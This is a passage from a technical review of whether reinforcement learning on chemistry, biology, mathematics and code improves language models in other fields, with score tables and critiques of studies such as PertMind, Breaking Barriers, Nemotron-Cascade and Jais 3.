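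Wang and colleagues also tried GRPO alone, without the first two stages. The original Llama model's accuracy rose from 26% to 80% on predicting whether a reaction gives a high yield, a yes-or-no question, but stayed at zero on systematic names, reaction prediction and retrosynthesis. A model can guess some yes-or-no answers correctly but will almost never guess an exact molecule, so GRPO had no correct answers to reinforce on those tasks. Chemistry models therefore usually go through SFT first, which makes it hard to attribute their side effects to reinforcement learning.

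Chem-R was tested for generalisation only within chemistry. On four tasks that were not in its training, it did much better than the original model. For example, it succeeded in improving a molecule's solubility 83% of the time, compared with 10% for the original model. But its training had included adjusting a molecule's preference for oil over water, a property closely related to solubility. *Training Large Language Models for Small-Molecule Design with Synthetic Task Scaling* (2026), from the drug company Genentech, reports similar transfer. RLVR on artificial design tasks that are quick to evaluate improved models at refining drug candidates, where a single evaluation can take hours or days. These results are useful to chemists, but they don't show whether such training improves models at law, programming or mathematics.

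The clearest before-and-after scores outside chemistry come from supervised training. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions paired with bare answers, without any reasoning. They compared three methods: adjusting all the model's parameters, adding a small set of new ones (a technique called LoRA), and adjusting only selected layers. The last column averages five tests of mathematics, programming and complex reasoning:

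| Method | Tasks like those in training | General chemistry | Outside chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chemistry training | 19.3 | 60.2 | 42.2 |
| All parameters | 59.7 | 57.7 | 33.6 |
| LoRA | 28.6 | 60.4 | 42.7 |
| Selected layers | 29.6 | 60.2 | 44.0 |

Adjusting all the parameters improved the model by far the most on the training tasks, but lowered its score outside chemistry by 8.6 points. The lighter methods improved it less on the training tasks and preserved its other abilities. The largest gain outside chemistry was 1.8 points, which is little evidence of transfer.

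The fully adjusted model may have done worse on other tasks because it had mostly stopped reasoning. Only 8.9% of its responses to chemistry questions contained a complete block of reasoning, compared with 87.9% before training. RLVR is unlikely to cause that failure when reasoning helps the model earn rewards, so these losses may overstate the risk from RLVR. Tu and colleagues also trained the model on physics answers, and the same outside average fell to 16.3 when they adjusted all the parameters.

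*A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions* (2025) reports a milder result for a larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct. After supervised training on chemistry, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved marginally. GSM8K is too easy to reveal much about a model of that size.

The evidence from chemistry and materials therefore doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning on science problems makes language models better at other things. It clearly improves performance on related chemistry tasks, and ether0 lost the ability to chat over the full course of its training. But that loss doesn't show whether ether0 got better or worse at solving mathematics problems, which its developers didn't report.

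Outside researchers could test whether ether0's training made it better at other subjects. FutureHouse released ether0's weights, and the Mistral model it started from is also public, so they could give both models the same tests in mathematics, programming and law. The graders would have to accept answers in any format, or the tests would mostly measure ether0's trouble following instructions. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, the researchers would also need a copy of the model from just before the last phase of training.

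## Models trained on biological data

A mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. A solver can work out the primes below 20 from the definition of a prime, but can't work out which protein a drug blocks without already knowing something about the drug. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) describes biological thinking as a mixture of database-scale recall and insight into mechanisms that vary with context.

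Learning to check calculations can help a model in any subject, but learning a fact about one enzyme helps only with questions about that enzyme. If training on biology mostly teaches facts, it should do little to improve a model's performance in programming or law.

### Questions from research papers

Hsu and colleagues used language models to write 345,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice, from 77,700 research articles. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 150,000 of the questions, sampling five answers to each. The scores before and after, in per cent, were:

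| Test | Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) | 108 | 42.7 | 46.2 |
| SeqQA (DNA and protein sequences) | 600 | 8.4 | 22.3 |
| Cloning Scenarios (multi-step work with DNA) | 33 | 5.8 | 15.2 |
| PubMedQA (yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts) | 1,000 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| GPQA Diamond, biology only | 19 | 42.6 | 62.1 |
| Average of the five tests | | 33.7 | 42.8 |

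The GPQA gain accounts for 43% of the rise in the average but amounts to fewer than four questions. The SeqQA gain covers many more questions, but the original model scored lower than guessing would on a multiple-choice test. It probably failed to finish many of its answers within the 4,096-token limit. Hsu and colleagues trained it under the same limit, so it may have learned to finish in time as well as to handle sequences better. Training did not improve the score on PubMedQA, where the original model already did well.

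The choice of topics also mattered less than one would expect if the model were mainly learning facts. Reinforcement learning on 50,000 BioAlchemy questions raised the average to 40.4%. The same training on 29,000 biology questions from another collection, Nemotron-Science, raised it to 39.2%, even though 40% of those questions concern molecular biology, compared with 2% of recent biology papers. The model therefore seems to learn something similar from both sets, which could be a reasoning skill or practice in answering this type of question briefly. Tests in mathematics or law might have helped distinguish these possibilities, but Hsu and colleagues report only biological and biomedical tests.

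Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did less well. The model averaged 36.2% after Hsu and colleagues trained it to imitate a larger model's solutions to 50,000 BioAlchemy questions.

### Rewards from laboratory measurements

*PertMind* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) takes the answers to its questions from experiments, whereas questions written from papers depend on a language model's reading of those papers. Each question names a drug, a gene and a cell line (a population of cells that a laboratory can keep growing). The model predicts whether the drug raises, lowers or doesn't change the gene's activity in those cells.

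The answers come from Tahoe-100M, an atlas of about 100 million single-cell profiles. Wu and colleagues count a gene as "up" if its activity rises by at least 50%, and as "down" if it falls by at least a third, provided the change is statistically significant. They count it as "no" if it is active enough to measure, its activity changes by less than about 15%, and there is no statistical sign of an effect. They drop the cases in between from both training and testing, so the tests leave out the most doubtful ones.

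They trained Qwen3-4B-Base as follows:

1. A retrieval program adds background to each question: what the drug acts on, what the gene does, and measured results from similar cases in the training data. It also lists up to three pathways, or chains of interacting molecules, that include the gene.
2. The base model writes eight solutions to each question. A filter keeps those that reach the right answer, follow the required structure and cite evidence from the prompt. One round of SFT then trains the model on these solutions, all of them its own work.
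3. GRPO takes over for three passes through the questions, again with eight answers to each.

The reward in the last stage has three parts:

reward = gene + 0.15 × pathways + 0.05 × format

The gene term is 1 if the prediction for the gene is right and 0 otherwise. The pathway term is the share of pathways for which the model correctly predicts whether activity goes up, down or neither, judged from the other genes in each pathway. The format term is 1 if a program can read the answer. An answer that gets the gene wrong therefore scores at most 0.20, while one that gets it right scores at least 1.

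The pathway term has more influence than its small weight suggests because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight answers are wrong about the gene, but two get every pathway right and the other six get none, the two receive an advantage of +1.73 and the six receive −0.58. They would receive the same advantages if the two had been the only correct answers. The model can therefore still learn about pathways from questions that would otherwise have given it no training signal.

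Other developers have used different sources of reward. BioReason, a specialised model surveyed by Ferdinan and colleagues, combines a language model with a numerical representation of DNA, and its developers used GRPO to train it to predict disease pathways. Wu and colleagues describe OwkinZero, which learned from curated drug-discovery questions with checkable answers. Owkin's *Teaching AI with reinforcement learning in a biology video game* describes a game in which a model traces changes across a network of genes back to the gene that started them.

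Experiments are slow, so some developers use a model's predictions instead. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* describes how rBio was trained using TranscriptFormer, an existing model of cells. The developers asked rBio questions such as whether two genes are likely to be active together, and scaled the reward to TranscriptFormer's estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct. In *CellDuality* (2026), a model predicts how a cell will respond to a drug, then tries to infer the drug from that prediction. The reward depends on how well it recovers the drug. This measures consistency, so it could also reinforce predictions that are consistent but wrong.

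### PertMind on new cell lines

Wu and colleagues kept five cell lines out of training and tested PertMind on them. On average, it matched or slightly exceeded a system built on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a much larger commercial model, at predicting both whether a gene's activity changes and in which direction.

Wu and colleagues also compared versions of the model with parts of the training removed. SFT improved substantially on the base model. Reinforcement learning with the gene reward alone added a modest improvement, and the pathway reward added more. Listing the pathways in the prompt without rewarding predictions about them didn't help. When they shuffled the pathway answers at random, the model ended up worse than after SFT, so the benefit depended on correct biology, not just on having an extra reward.

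The cell lines were new to the model, but the drugs and genes often weren't. The prompt could include the measured effect of the same drug on the same gene in another cell line. A rule that copied the most common result from the other cell lines might therefore do quite well. Wu and colleagues compared PertMind with random guessing and several specialised models, but not with this rule, so it is unclear how much the model had to reason about the new cells.

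### Tasks that PertMind never practised

Wu and colleagues next tested PertMind on four biological tasks it had not been trained on. In these tasks, a perturbation is a deliberate change to a cell, such as switching a gene on or off.

| Task | Test | Result | Compared with the base model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a perturbation from its effects | Rank 69 candidates for each change observed in human T cells | Close to CellNavi, a specialised model | Yes |
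| Identify two perturbations made together | Rank 105 genes for each of 131 pairs | Better than CellNavi on the harder gene of the pair, worse on the easier one | No |
| Predict the hits of a genetic screen | Write a briefing for a larger model, which then picks 100 genes, for 334 screens | Improved all three larger models | No |
| Name the biological process that a set of genes carries out | Write background for GPT-4 or GeneAgent, for 1,106 sets | Names closer to the human-written ones | No |

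The T-cell task gives the best evidence of transfer, because Wu and colleagues also tested the base model and the copy after SFT. PertMind did much better than both, even though it had learned to predict effects from causes and now had to do the reverse. The type of perturbation had also changed, from drugs to genes that researchers switched on or off. CellNavi was still more accurate on average, but its accuracy dropped sharply for some genes, while PertMind's varied less.

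For the other three tasks, no score isolates the effect of the training. PertMind's briefings clearly contained something useful about each screen, because on a sample of 36 screens, a briefing written for a different screen did not produce the same gain, and a generic note helped less. But Wu and colleagues did not test briefings written by Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model might have written helpful ones before it saw any drug data, and the larger model did the ranking in any case.

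Wu and colleagues call these abilities emergent. PertMind's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, defines the word narrowly, to mean that the ability appears on a task that was absent from the training. By that definition, an ability can be emergent even if the base model already had it to some degree. The base model did sometimes answer the drug questions correctly before any training.

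### Retention of general knowledge

Unlike the developers of ether0, Wu and colleagues tested general knowledge before and after training, using MMLU and CMMLU, a similar Chinese test with 67 subjects. They ran each test with no worked examples in the prompt and with five, and repeated everything five times.

PertMind's accuracy on MMLU stayed close to that of the base model and the SFT copy, with what Wu and colleagues call "small and consistent reductions". They plot the scores but don't state the size of the loss. The scores are evidence that the model kept its general knowledge, but they show no sign of a gain. If learning to reason about cells had improved the model's general reasoning, its average might have risen, since MMLU includes subjects such as mathematics and law. A few subjects could still have improved without raising the average.

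Both tests are multiple-choice, so they would probably not detect the kind of damage seen in ether0. A model can lose the ability to hold a conversation or follow a detailed instruction and still choose the right answer. Wu and colleagues also show PertMind answering one free-form question, about how the cancer drug vemurafenib affects a gene in melanoma cells, but only as an illustration.

The training method may explain why so little was lost. GRPO penalized the model for drifting from its state after SFT, and SFT gave less weight to isolated low-probability tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest that both helped but tested neither. They also used LoRA, the lighter method that preserved a model's other abilities in the chemistry experiments by Tu and colleagues.

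### Longer training and unfamiliar biology

PertMind is a single model with a single recipe. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, trained more than 100 models to see what each stage of training contributes. They attached specialised models of DNA, RNA and proteins to small language models, mainly Qwen3 with 1.7 billion or 4 billion parameters, and set three tasks:

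- **DNA:** name the disease that a mutation contributes to, given the pathway it disrupts. The 1,449 examples come from BioReason, and the unfamiliar test uses pathways absent from training.
- **RNA:** choose the best drug target among five genes for a given disease and cell type. The unfamiliar test uses hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer.
- **Proteins:** predict what a protein does. The unfamiliar test uses two species absent from training.

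SFT kept raising scores on familiar cases long after scores on unfamiliar ones had peaked. On the DNA task, the smaller Qwen model's accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 68% after one pass through the examples to 90% after 16. On unfamiliar pathways, it peaked at about 73% after two to four passes and fell back to 68% after 32. On the RNA task, accuracy on the unfamiliar disease fell by roughly 18 points from its peak.

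Adding new examples did not cause this decline. Fesser and colleagues trained the smaller model for a single pass on between 4,000 and 20,000 proteins. Its score, which balances missed functions against wrongly predicted ones and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.17 to 0.23 on familiar species and from 0.11 to 0.22 on unfamiliar ones. The gains flattened as the data grew but didn't reverse. The decline on the other tasks therefore seems to come from repeating examples.

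A plausible explanation is that SFT rewards the model for closely matching the written solutions. In the early passes, the model can improve the match by learning what many examples share, such as how a change in one gene spreads along a pathway. After that, it can improve mostly by learning details of individual examples, such as which gene is linked to which disease. Those details help with familiar pathways but can mislead the model on new ones. Fesser and colleagues argue that biology is especially prone to this problem because a new pathway or species may work by a different mechanism, whereas new problems in mathematics and code often keep the structure of old ones.

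*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* reports the reverse pattern, with scores outside the training domain falling first and recovering later. Longer SFT therefore does not always help or always harm transfer. The experiments differed in their tasks, number of examples and number of repetitions.

Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved scores on both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Accuracy on unfamiliar DNA pathways rose by about 5 points. Fesser and colleagues also trained a Gemma model on the RNA task to check the results outside the Qwen family. Between the first and sixteenth passes over the data, it gained 8 points on familiar diseases and 15 on the unfamiliar one. Repetition may do less harm in reinforcement learning than in SFT because the model writes new answers on every pass instead of copying the same text.

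Fesser and colleagues also tried different ways of splitting eight passes between SFT and reinforcement learning. One to three passes of SFT followed by reinforcement learning generally worked best on unfamiliar cases, with a peak of about 78% on DNA. With all eight passes spent on SFT, the smaller Qwen model scored 71% and Gemma 68%. Reinforcement learning alone also did worse than the mixtures. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because each of its passes takes more computation.

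Further pretraining on general biological text, before either method was applied, improved results at almost every later stage. After reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model was about 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar DNA pathways with this pretraining than without it. The text contained no examples of the task, so the gain is consistent with the view that these models are short of biological knowledge as well as reasoning skill.

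The tests on unfamiliar data may be easier than they sound. The DNA data has 298 pathways but only 37 diseases, so a new pathway will often lead to a disease that was in the training data. One question is about a mutation in the gene SOD1, and the answer is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. This link is so well known that a model could recall it without using the pathway. On proteins, the larger Qwen model scored higher on the unfamiliar species than on the familiar ones, at just over 0.30 compared with 0.27.

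### Transfer within biology and out of it

Wu and colleagues see perturbation data as a route to "general-purpose biological reasoning", but "general-purpose" here covers only biology. Predicting a drug's effect and naming what a group of genes does are different tasks that draw on much of the same knowledge, such as which genes work together. A model that learned more of this knowledge in training could improve at both tasks without getting better at debugging programs.

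The term "out-of-domain" can cause the same confusion. Fesser and colleagues use it for new pathways, diseases and species, but most studies of transfer from mathematics would count all of these as in-domain. Their results help a biologist judge whether a model will perform well on an unfamiliar species, but they don't show whether the training improved its mathematics.

Of the three studies, only *PertMind* includes tests outside biology and medicine, and those scores fell slightly. Science training in GURU improved mathematics scores, but Cheng and colleagues never trained a copy of the model on the biology problems alone, so it is unclear whether those problems contributed to the gain.

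## Comparisons of released models with the models they were built from

Hardly any of the science-trained models come with separate scores for law, finance or medicine. Released reasoning models offer another way to look for effects in those fields, because developers often also publish the model they started from, and anyone can give both the same tests. Huan and colleagues did this for models trained in mathematics. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) covered more training subjects and used tests further from those subjects, then ran a controlled experiment.

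### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues began with 466 models on Hugging Face whose descriptions mentioned reasoning. They confirmed that 31 had gone through reinforcement learning, and 12 of those met their other conditions, such as public training data. They then added one more model and some larger versions, for a total of 18. They compared each model with its base on 16 tests: four in mathematics, seven in programming and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning. Those five are PubMedQA and MedQA (medicine), LegalBench (law), FinBench (finance) and TabFact (checking statements against tables).

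On average, the trained models gained 2.9 percentage points in their training domains and lost 3.2 elsewhere. Five models with swings of more than 20 points have a large effect on both figures:

| Model | Training domain | Change in-domain | Change out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B | Code, mathematics | +7.0 | −26.4 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-7B | Code | +30.1 | −23.3 |
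| Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-14B | Code | +25.0 | +24.3 |
| Thespis-Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | −26.0 | −4.7 |
| Fino1-8B | Finance | −3.8 | −27.9 |
| Average of these five | | +6.4 | −11.6 |
| Average of the other 13 | | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 18 | | +2.9 | −3.2 |

Without the five, the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain changes shrinks from 6.1 points to 1.5.

Some of the large swings probably have little to do with reasoning. The Absolute Zero models started from pretrained coding models that hadn't learned to follow instructions. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 67.3% on MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, but the 7-billion and 14-billion versions scored 0.5% and 5.0%. Larger models of the same family can't be that much worse at programming, so they must have failed to answer in a form the scoring program accepted. After training, they scored 76.8%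 and 81.7%. Skywork's score on TabFact fell from 64.2% to 7.1%. The task is to judge whether a statement is true, so guessing should score about 50%, and here training seems to have caused the formatting failure instead of fixing it.

The way Hu and colleagues combined the tests matters too. They weighted each test by its number of questions and attempts:

change = Σ (questions × attempts × change in accuracy) / Σ (questions × attempts)

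A test with many questions can therefore outweigh all the others combined. The 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model improved on six of its nine out-of-domain tests, and its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, rose from 11.4% to 80.1%. Its overall out-of-domain change is still −23.3 points, mainly because its score fell from 61.7% to 17.5% on LegalBench, which has a very large number of questions. If all nine tests count equally, the change is +14.1 points.

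Recalculating all 18 models this way leaves the average in-domain gain at about 2.5 points but changes the average out-of-domain result from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of about 0.5. By either method, the median model lost about two points outside its training domain, so a small loss was typical.

Even a correct figure might not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, because a developer can change a model in other ways between two releases. Hu and colleagues list Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B as trained on instruction-following, and its out-of-domain gain of 13.2 points is the second largest in the study. But its AIME 2024 score rose from 2.9% to 56.2%, so it almost certainly had a lot of training in mathematics as well.

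The test settings may also have lowered some models' scores. DeepCoder-14B was trained on programming problems, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, fell from 40.0% to 35.7%. Hu and colleagues capped answers at about 16,000 tokens, and a model that has learned to write longer solutions will hit that cap more often.

### One small model trained three ways

The controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Hu and colleagues took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned to write out its reasoning by imitating DeepSeek R1. They trained one copy on 40,000 mathematics problems, another on 40,000 programming problems and a third on 40,000 knowledge questions, from which they had removed mathematics, code and simple recall of facts. All three runs used GRPO for one pass through the data, with the same settings. These are the scores on 11 of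 the 16 tests, in per cent:

| Test | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
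| LegalBench | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| MedQA | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| PubMedQA | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |

None of the three copies made a statistically significant gain across its out-of-domain tests as a whole, and the one trained on mathematics and the one trained on code both got significantly worse. Mathematics training did raise scores by three or four points on most of the programming tests shown, but code training didn't improve mathematics scores.

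Nothing transferred to law, where no score changed by more than half a point. All three copies scored lower in finance. In medicine, they scored lower on MedQA and higher on PubMedQA, so the results there don't clearly show either transfer or harm.

The copy trained on knowledge questions got better at those questions, with average reward up by 71%, but it got worse at the knowledge tests and significantly better at mathematics. Most of the mathematics improvement came from AIME, where it gained 4.4 points and scored slightly higher than the copy trained on mathematics. That gain is only about one more correct answer per attempt at the exam. The significance test also treats 16 attempts at one problem as if they were attempts at 16 different problems, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

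Hu and colleagues also tested copies saved during mathematics training to see how transfer changes over time, and the scores give another reason not to rely on small differences. The copy saved after one pass scored 72.6% on MATH500 and 77.5% on AMC, a school contest. The main mathematics copy, also trained for one pass, scored 87.1% and 68.8%. Hu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. Among the copies saved during training, in-domain scores had risen by 1.7 points after 100 steps and 4.7 after 1,200, while out-of-domain scores had fallen by 0.3 and 1.5 points.

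They also repeated the mathematics training on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and concluded that the base model makes little difference, since the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain gains was about five points for both Llama and Qwen. But the Llama model's out-of-domain scores rose by a significant 1.4 points, while the Qwen model's fell by 1.8. Llama's rise includes a jump on MedQA from 20.1% to 53.5%. It can't have learned that much medicine from mathematics problems, so most of the jump probably came from giving answers in a usable form.

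### Structured and unstructured reasoning

Hu and colleagues explain their results by the kind of reasoning each domain needs. They call mathematics and code "structured", because solutions follow definite logical steps, and law, finance and medicine "unstructured", because they need judgement and background knowledge. They suggest that skills transfer between domains with similar patterns of reasoning. In their account, unstructured reasoning includes the elements of structured reasoning, so training on knowledge questions can help with mathematics but not the reverse.

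To check the first part, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 test questions and GPT-4o label each step of the solutions with one of eight types, such as planning, carrying out a step or verifying. They then measured how much the mix of step types differed between domains, using the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of step type i in the two domains. J is zero if the shares are identical. With only two step types, split 60/40 in one domain and 40/60 in the other, J is about 0.16. The measured values were:

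| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 0.18 |
| Mathematics and knowledge | 0.29 |
| Code and knowledge | 0.69 |
| Between tests within mathematics | 0.15 |
| Between tests within code | 0.14 |
| Between tests within knowledge | 0.19 |

Mathematics and code are the closest pair of domains, but training on mathematics helped with code while training on code didn't help with mathematics. Likewise, training on knowledge questions helped with mathematics, but not the reverse. Similarity alone can't explain this, because the divergence between two domains is the same in both directions. If unstructured reasoning contains structured reasoning, that could explain one of the two mismatches, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure whether it does. Knowledge training should then also help with programming, yet the HumanEval score fell by six points.

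The distances between tests within a domain also fit the theory poorly. Two knowledge tests differ by 0.19 on average, almost the same as the 0.18 between mathematics and code. If skills can carry over from mathematics to code at that distance, they should also carry over from one knowledge subject to another. Yet the knowledge copy got worse in its own domain.

A simpler explanation is that a model needs facts to answer legal and medical questions, and RLVR on other subjects doesn't supply them. The experiment used a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 26.1% on MedQA, hardly better than guessing. Better reasoning can't do much for a model that lacks the medical facts. A larger model might have the facts but use them poorly, in which case mathematics training could still help.

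DeepCoder-14B's base model scored 78.1% on MedQA and 81.9% on LegalBench. After training on code, the scores were 79.1% and 82.1%. This hints that a model can have considerable knowledge of medicine and law and still gain little in those fields from training on code, though the high starting scores also left less room for improvement.

### Scores after each stage of training

Some developers train a model by reinforcement learning on one domain at a time and publish its scores after each stage. These reports come closer to showing what each kind of training contributes. The models are also stronger than those in most academic experiments.

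Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, describe models that the chip company NVIDIA built from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. After supervised fine-tuning on many subjects, the models went through five stages of reinforcement learning. The first rewarded answers that people would prefer, as judged by another model. The others rewarded following instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and repairing software. For the 8-billion-parameter "thinking" model, the scores in per cent were:

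| Test | After SFT | Human preference | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (version 6) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
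| MMLU-Pro | 74.5 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 75.5 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |

The mathematics stage raised the AIME 2025 score by 7.9 points and had little effect on the other scores. Results were similar for the 14-billion-parameter model and a second 8-billion-parameter version. Across the three models, the stage changed MMLU-Pro by +0.2 to +0.5 points, LiveCodeBench by −0.3 to +2.2, and GPQA Diamond by −2.6 to −0.4. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the differences outside mathematics and programming to chance.

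In earlier experiments, mathematics training raised GPQA Diamond scores by 5 to 16 points. Those models started near 43%, while this one started at 65% and may have had less to gain from practice in finishing a solution. Wang and colleagues similarly explain the modest effect on programming by saying that their models already reasoned well before the mathematics stage.

The human-preference stage produced the largest gain in programming, raising the LiveCodeBench score by 10.6 points even though its prompts included no mathematics or programming. Wang and colleagues attribute this to shorter answers. The stage penalised long-winded and repetitive text, so the model finished more of its solutions within the length limit. The gain is a clear case of transfer from a distant domain, but the model may not have learned anything new about algorithms.

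*Jais 3* (2026), a report on Arabic-language models from MBZUAI and two companies, includes a similar experiment with better checks on noise. The developers trained a 3.7-billion-parameter model on five skills in turn: following instructions, adding vowel marks to Arabic text, analysing Arabic grammar, mathematics and code. They ran each test three times at the end of every stage. The mathematics stage raised the AIME 2025 score by 13.1 points, but raised MMLU-Pro by only 0.4 and a set of hard reasoning puzzles by only 0.1. Neither programming test improved.

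Mathematics training did, however, cut the model's error rate at adding vowel marks from 13.2% to 8.5%. The developers traced this apparent transfer between two very different skills to the model copying the text more accurately. If the model changed any letters of a passage while adding the marks, the scoring program counted the whole passage as wrong. The share of such passages fell from 9.5% to about 4.5% during the mathematics stage, which accounts for roughly all of the improvement.

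The instruction-following stage did more harm, lowering GSM8K by 12.0 points, MATH500 by 7.7 and MMLU-Pro by 4.1. Most of the decline came in the first 30 of the stage's 67 batches. Jais 3's developers suspect the cause was a change in how the model writes its answers, such as reasoning that never reaches a conclusion, but they didn't test this. *To Mix or To Merge*, however, reports that the same kind of training raised AIME scores by about ten points.

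*Jais 3* also describes a second copy trained on all five skills at once, with about the same number of questions per skill as in the staged run. This copy gained 25.4 points on AIME 2025, compared with 6.7 for the staged copy. On MMLU-Pro, it gained 0.8 points, while the staged copy lost 3.5. These results agree with the finding in *When Domains Interact* that mixing subjects prevents much of the damage from training on them in sequence. However, *Jais 3* reports only one run of each kind and one order of stages.

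None of these staged reports includes a stage on science alone. Other developers' stages mix subjects, so we can't isolate any single subject's contribution from their scores. For example, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes four stages of reinforcement learning, and the early ones combine mathematics with puzzles or code.

### Why frontier models don't settle the question

The leading commercial models are excellent at mathematics and also good at law, programming and planning, but this does not show that training on mathematics and science improved their other abilities. A developer that spends more on mathematics problems usually spends more on everything else too. It may use a larger model, more pretraining text, more examples written by experts, and reinforcement learning on legal questions or office tasks. Any of these confounding factors could improve legal answers even if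 the mathematics problems contributed nothing.

Between SFT and release, the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Cascade model gained 9.8 points on AIME 2025 and 14.7 on LiveCodeBench. Scores after each stage show that 10.6 of the 14.7 points came from the human-preference stage and 2.2 from the mathematics training. Someone who had only the scores from before and after, and knew that the model had trained heavily on mathematics, might wrongly credit the mathematics for much of the gain in programming.

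A model may also be good at many things because its developers trained it for each of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters, also from MBZUAI. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train separate copies for search, office-type knowledge work, using software tools, scientific reasoning and following instructions. They then merged the copies into one model and used SFT to fill the remaining gaps. The finished model can do both scientific problems and office work, but its skill at office work need not come from the science training.

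A model that excels at mathematics isn't necessarily strong elsewhere, either. NVIDIA's next model, which has 30 billion parameters, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. But Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* that it scored 76.1% on GPQA Diamond and 79.8% on MMLU-Pro, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 84.2% and 85.3%. They take this as a sign that their model needs more knowledge from pretraining. This comparison is also confounded, because the two models differ in almost everything.

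A fairer comparison is with Nemotron-3-Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model. The olympiad model scored 18.9 points higher on LiveCodeBench, but only 3.1 higher on GPQA Diamond and 1.5 higher on MMLU-Pro. The olympiad model's training covered many subjects, so even the small gains on the last two benchmarks may not have come from mathematics or code.

Comparing only finished models can obscure harm as well as exaggerate transfer. When a training stage made the olympiad model worse at a task, Yang and colleagues repaired the loss by training it to match an earlier copy that was better at that task. Someone who tested only the released model would find little damage and might wrongly conclude that the earlier stages had caused none.

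An outsider can't separate these effects without knowing what the model trained on, which developers seldom disclose. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that released reasoning models that read images as well as text mostly did worse than their base models on tests of perception and robustness. MiMo-VL-7B-RL was an exception and scored close to its base model. Phan and colleagues think it was protected because its developers mixed reasoning problems with other tasks, but the developers hadn't disclosed how they sampled or weighted those tasks. Phan and colleagues therefore tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves. Its perception score dropped by 7% when they trained it on reasoning alone, but didn't drop when they mixed in general data.

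The same secrecy affects text models. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.1 matches the older DeepSeek-R1-0528 on reasoning tests, but that its developers haven't published the technical details and probably used different data. Outsiders usually can't obtain the earlier versions of the most advanced commercial models either, so they have no earlier score to compare against.

A laboratory could answer the question for its own model by training it twice, once with the science problems and once with other problems in their place, and giving both versions the same tests in law, medicine and planning. Outsiders can't do this when the training mix is private, because they don't know which problems to replace.

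K2-Horizon may offer a better chance to test the effect of science training alone, because its developers have released training data, code and checkpoints from every stage. If those checkpoints include the copy trained on scientific reasoning, from before it was merged, anyone with enough computing power could compare it with the model it started from on subjects far from science. The model is more than ten times the size of any in the transfer tables.

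## Whether the gains are new ability or ability the model already had

A model that scores higher on legal or planning questions after training on science may have become better at reasoning. It may also have learned to put its answers where the scoring program reads them, to recall test questions it saw in pretraining, or to use more consistently a good method it had used only sometimes. Researchers have tested each of these explanations, mostly on models trained on mathematics or puzzles.

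### Answer format

Yang and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on different subjects. The copy trained on mathematics rose from 10.7% to 19.6% on GPQA during training. That is still below the 25% expected from guessing, so the gain is weak evidence of better scientific reasoning.

On a test like this,

score = share of answers the program can read × accuracy of those answers

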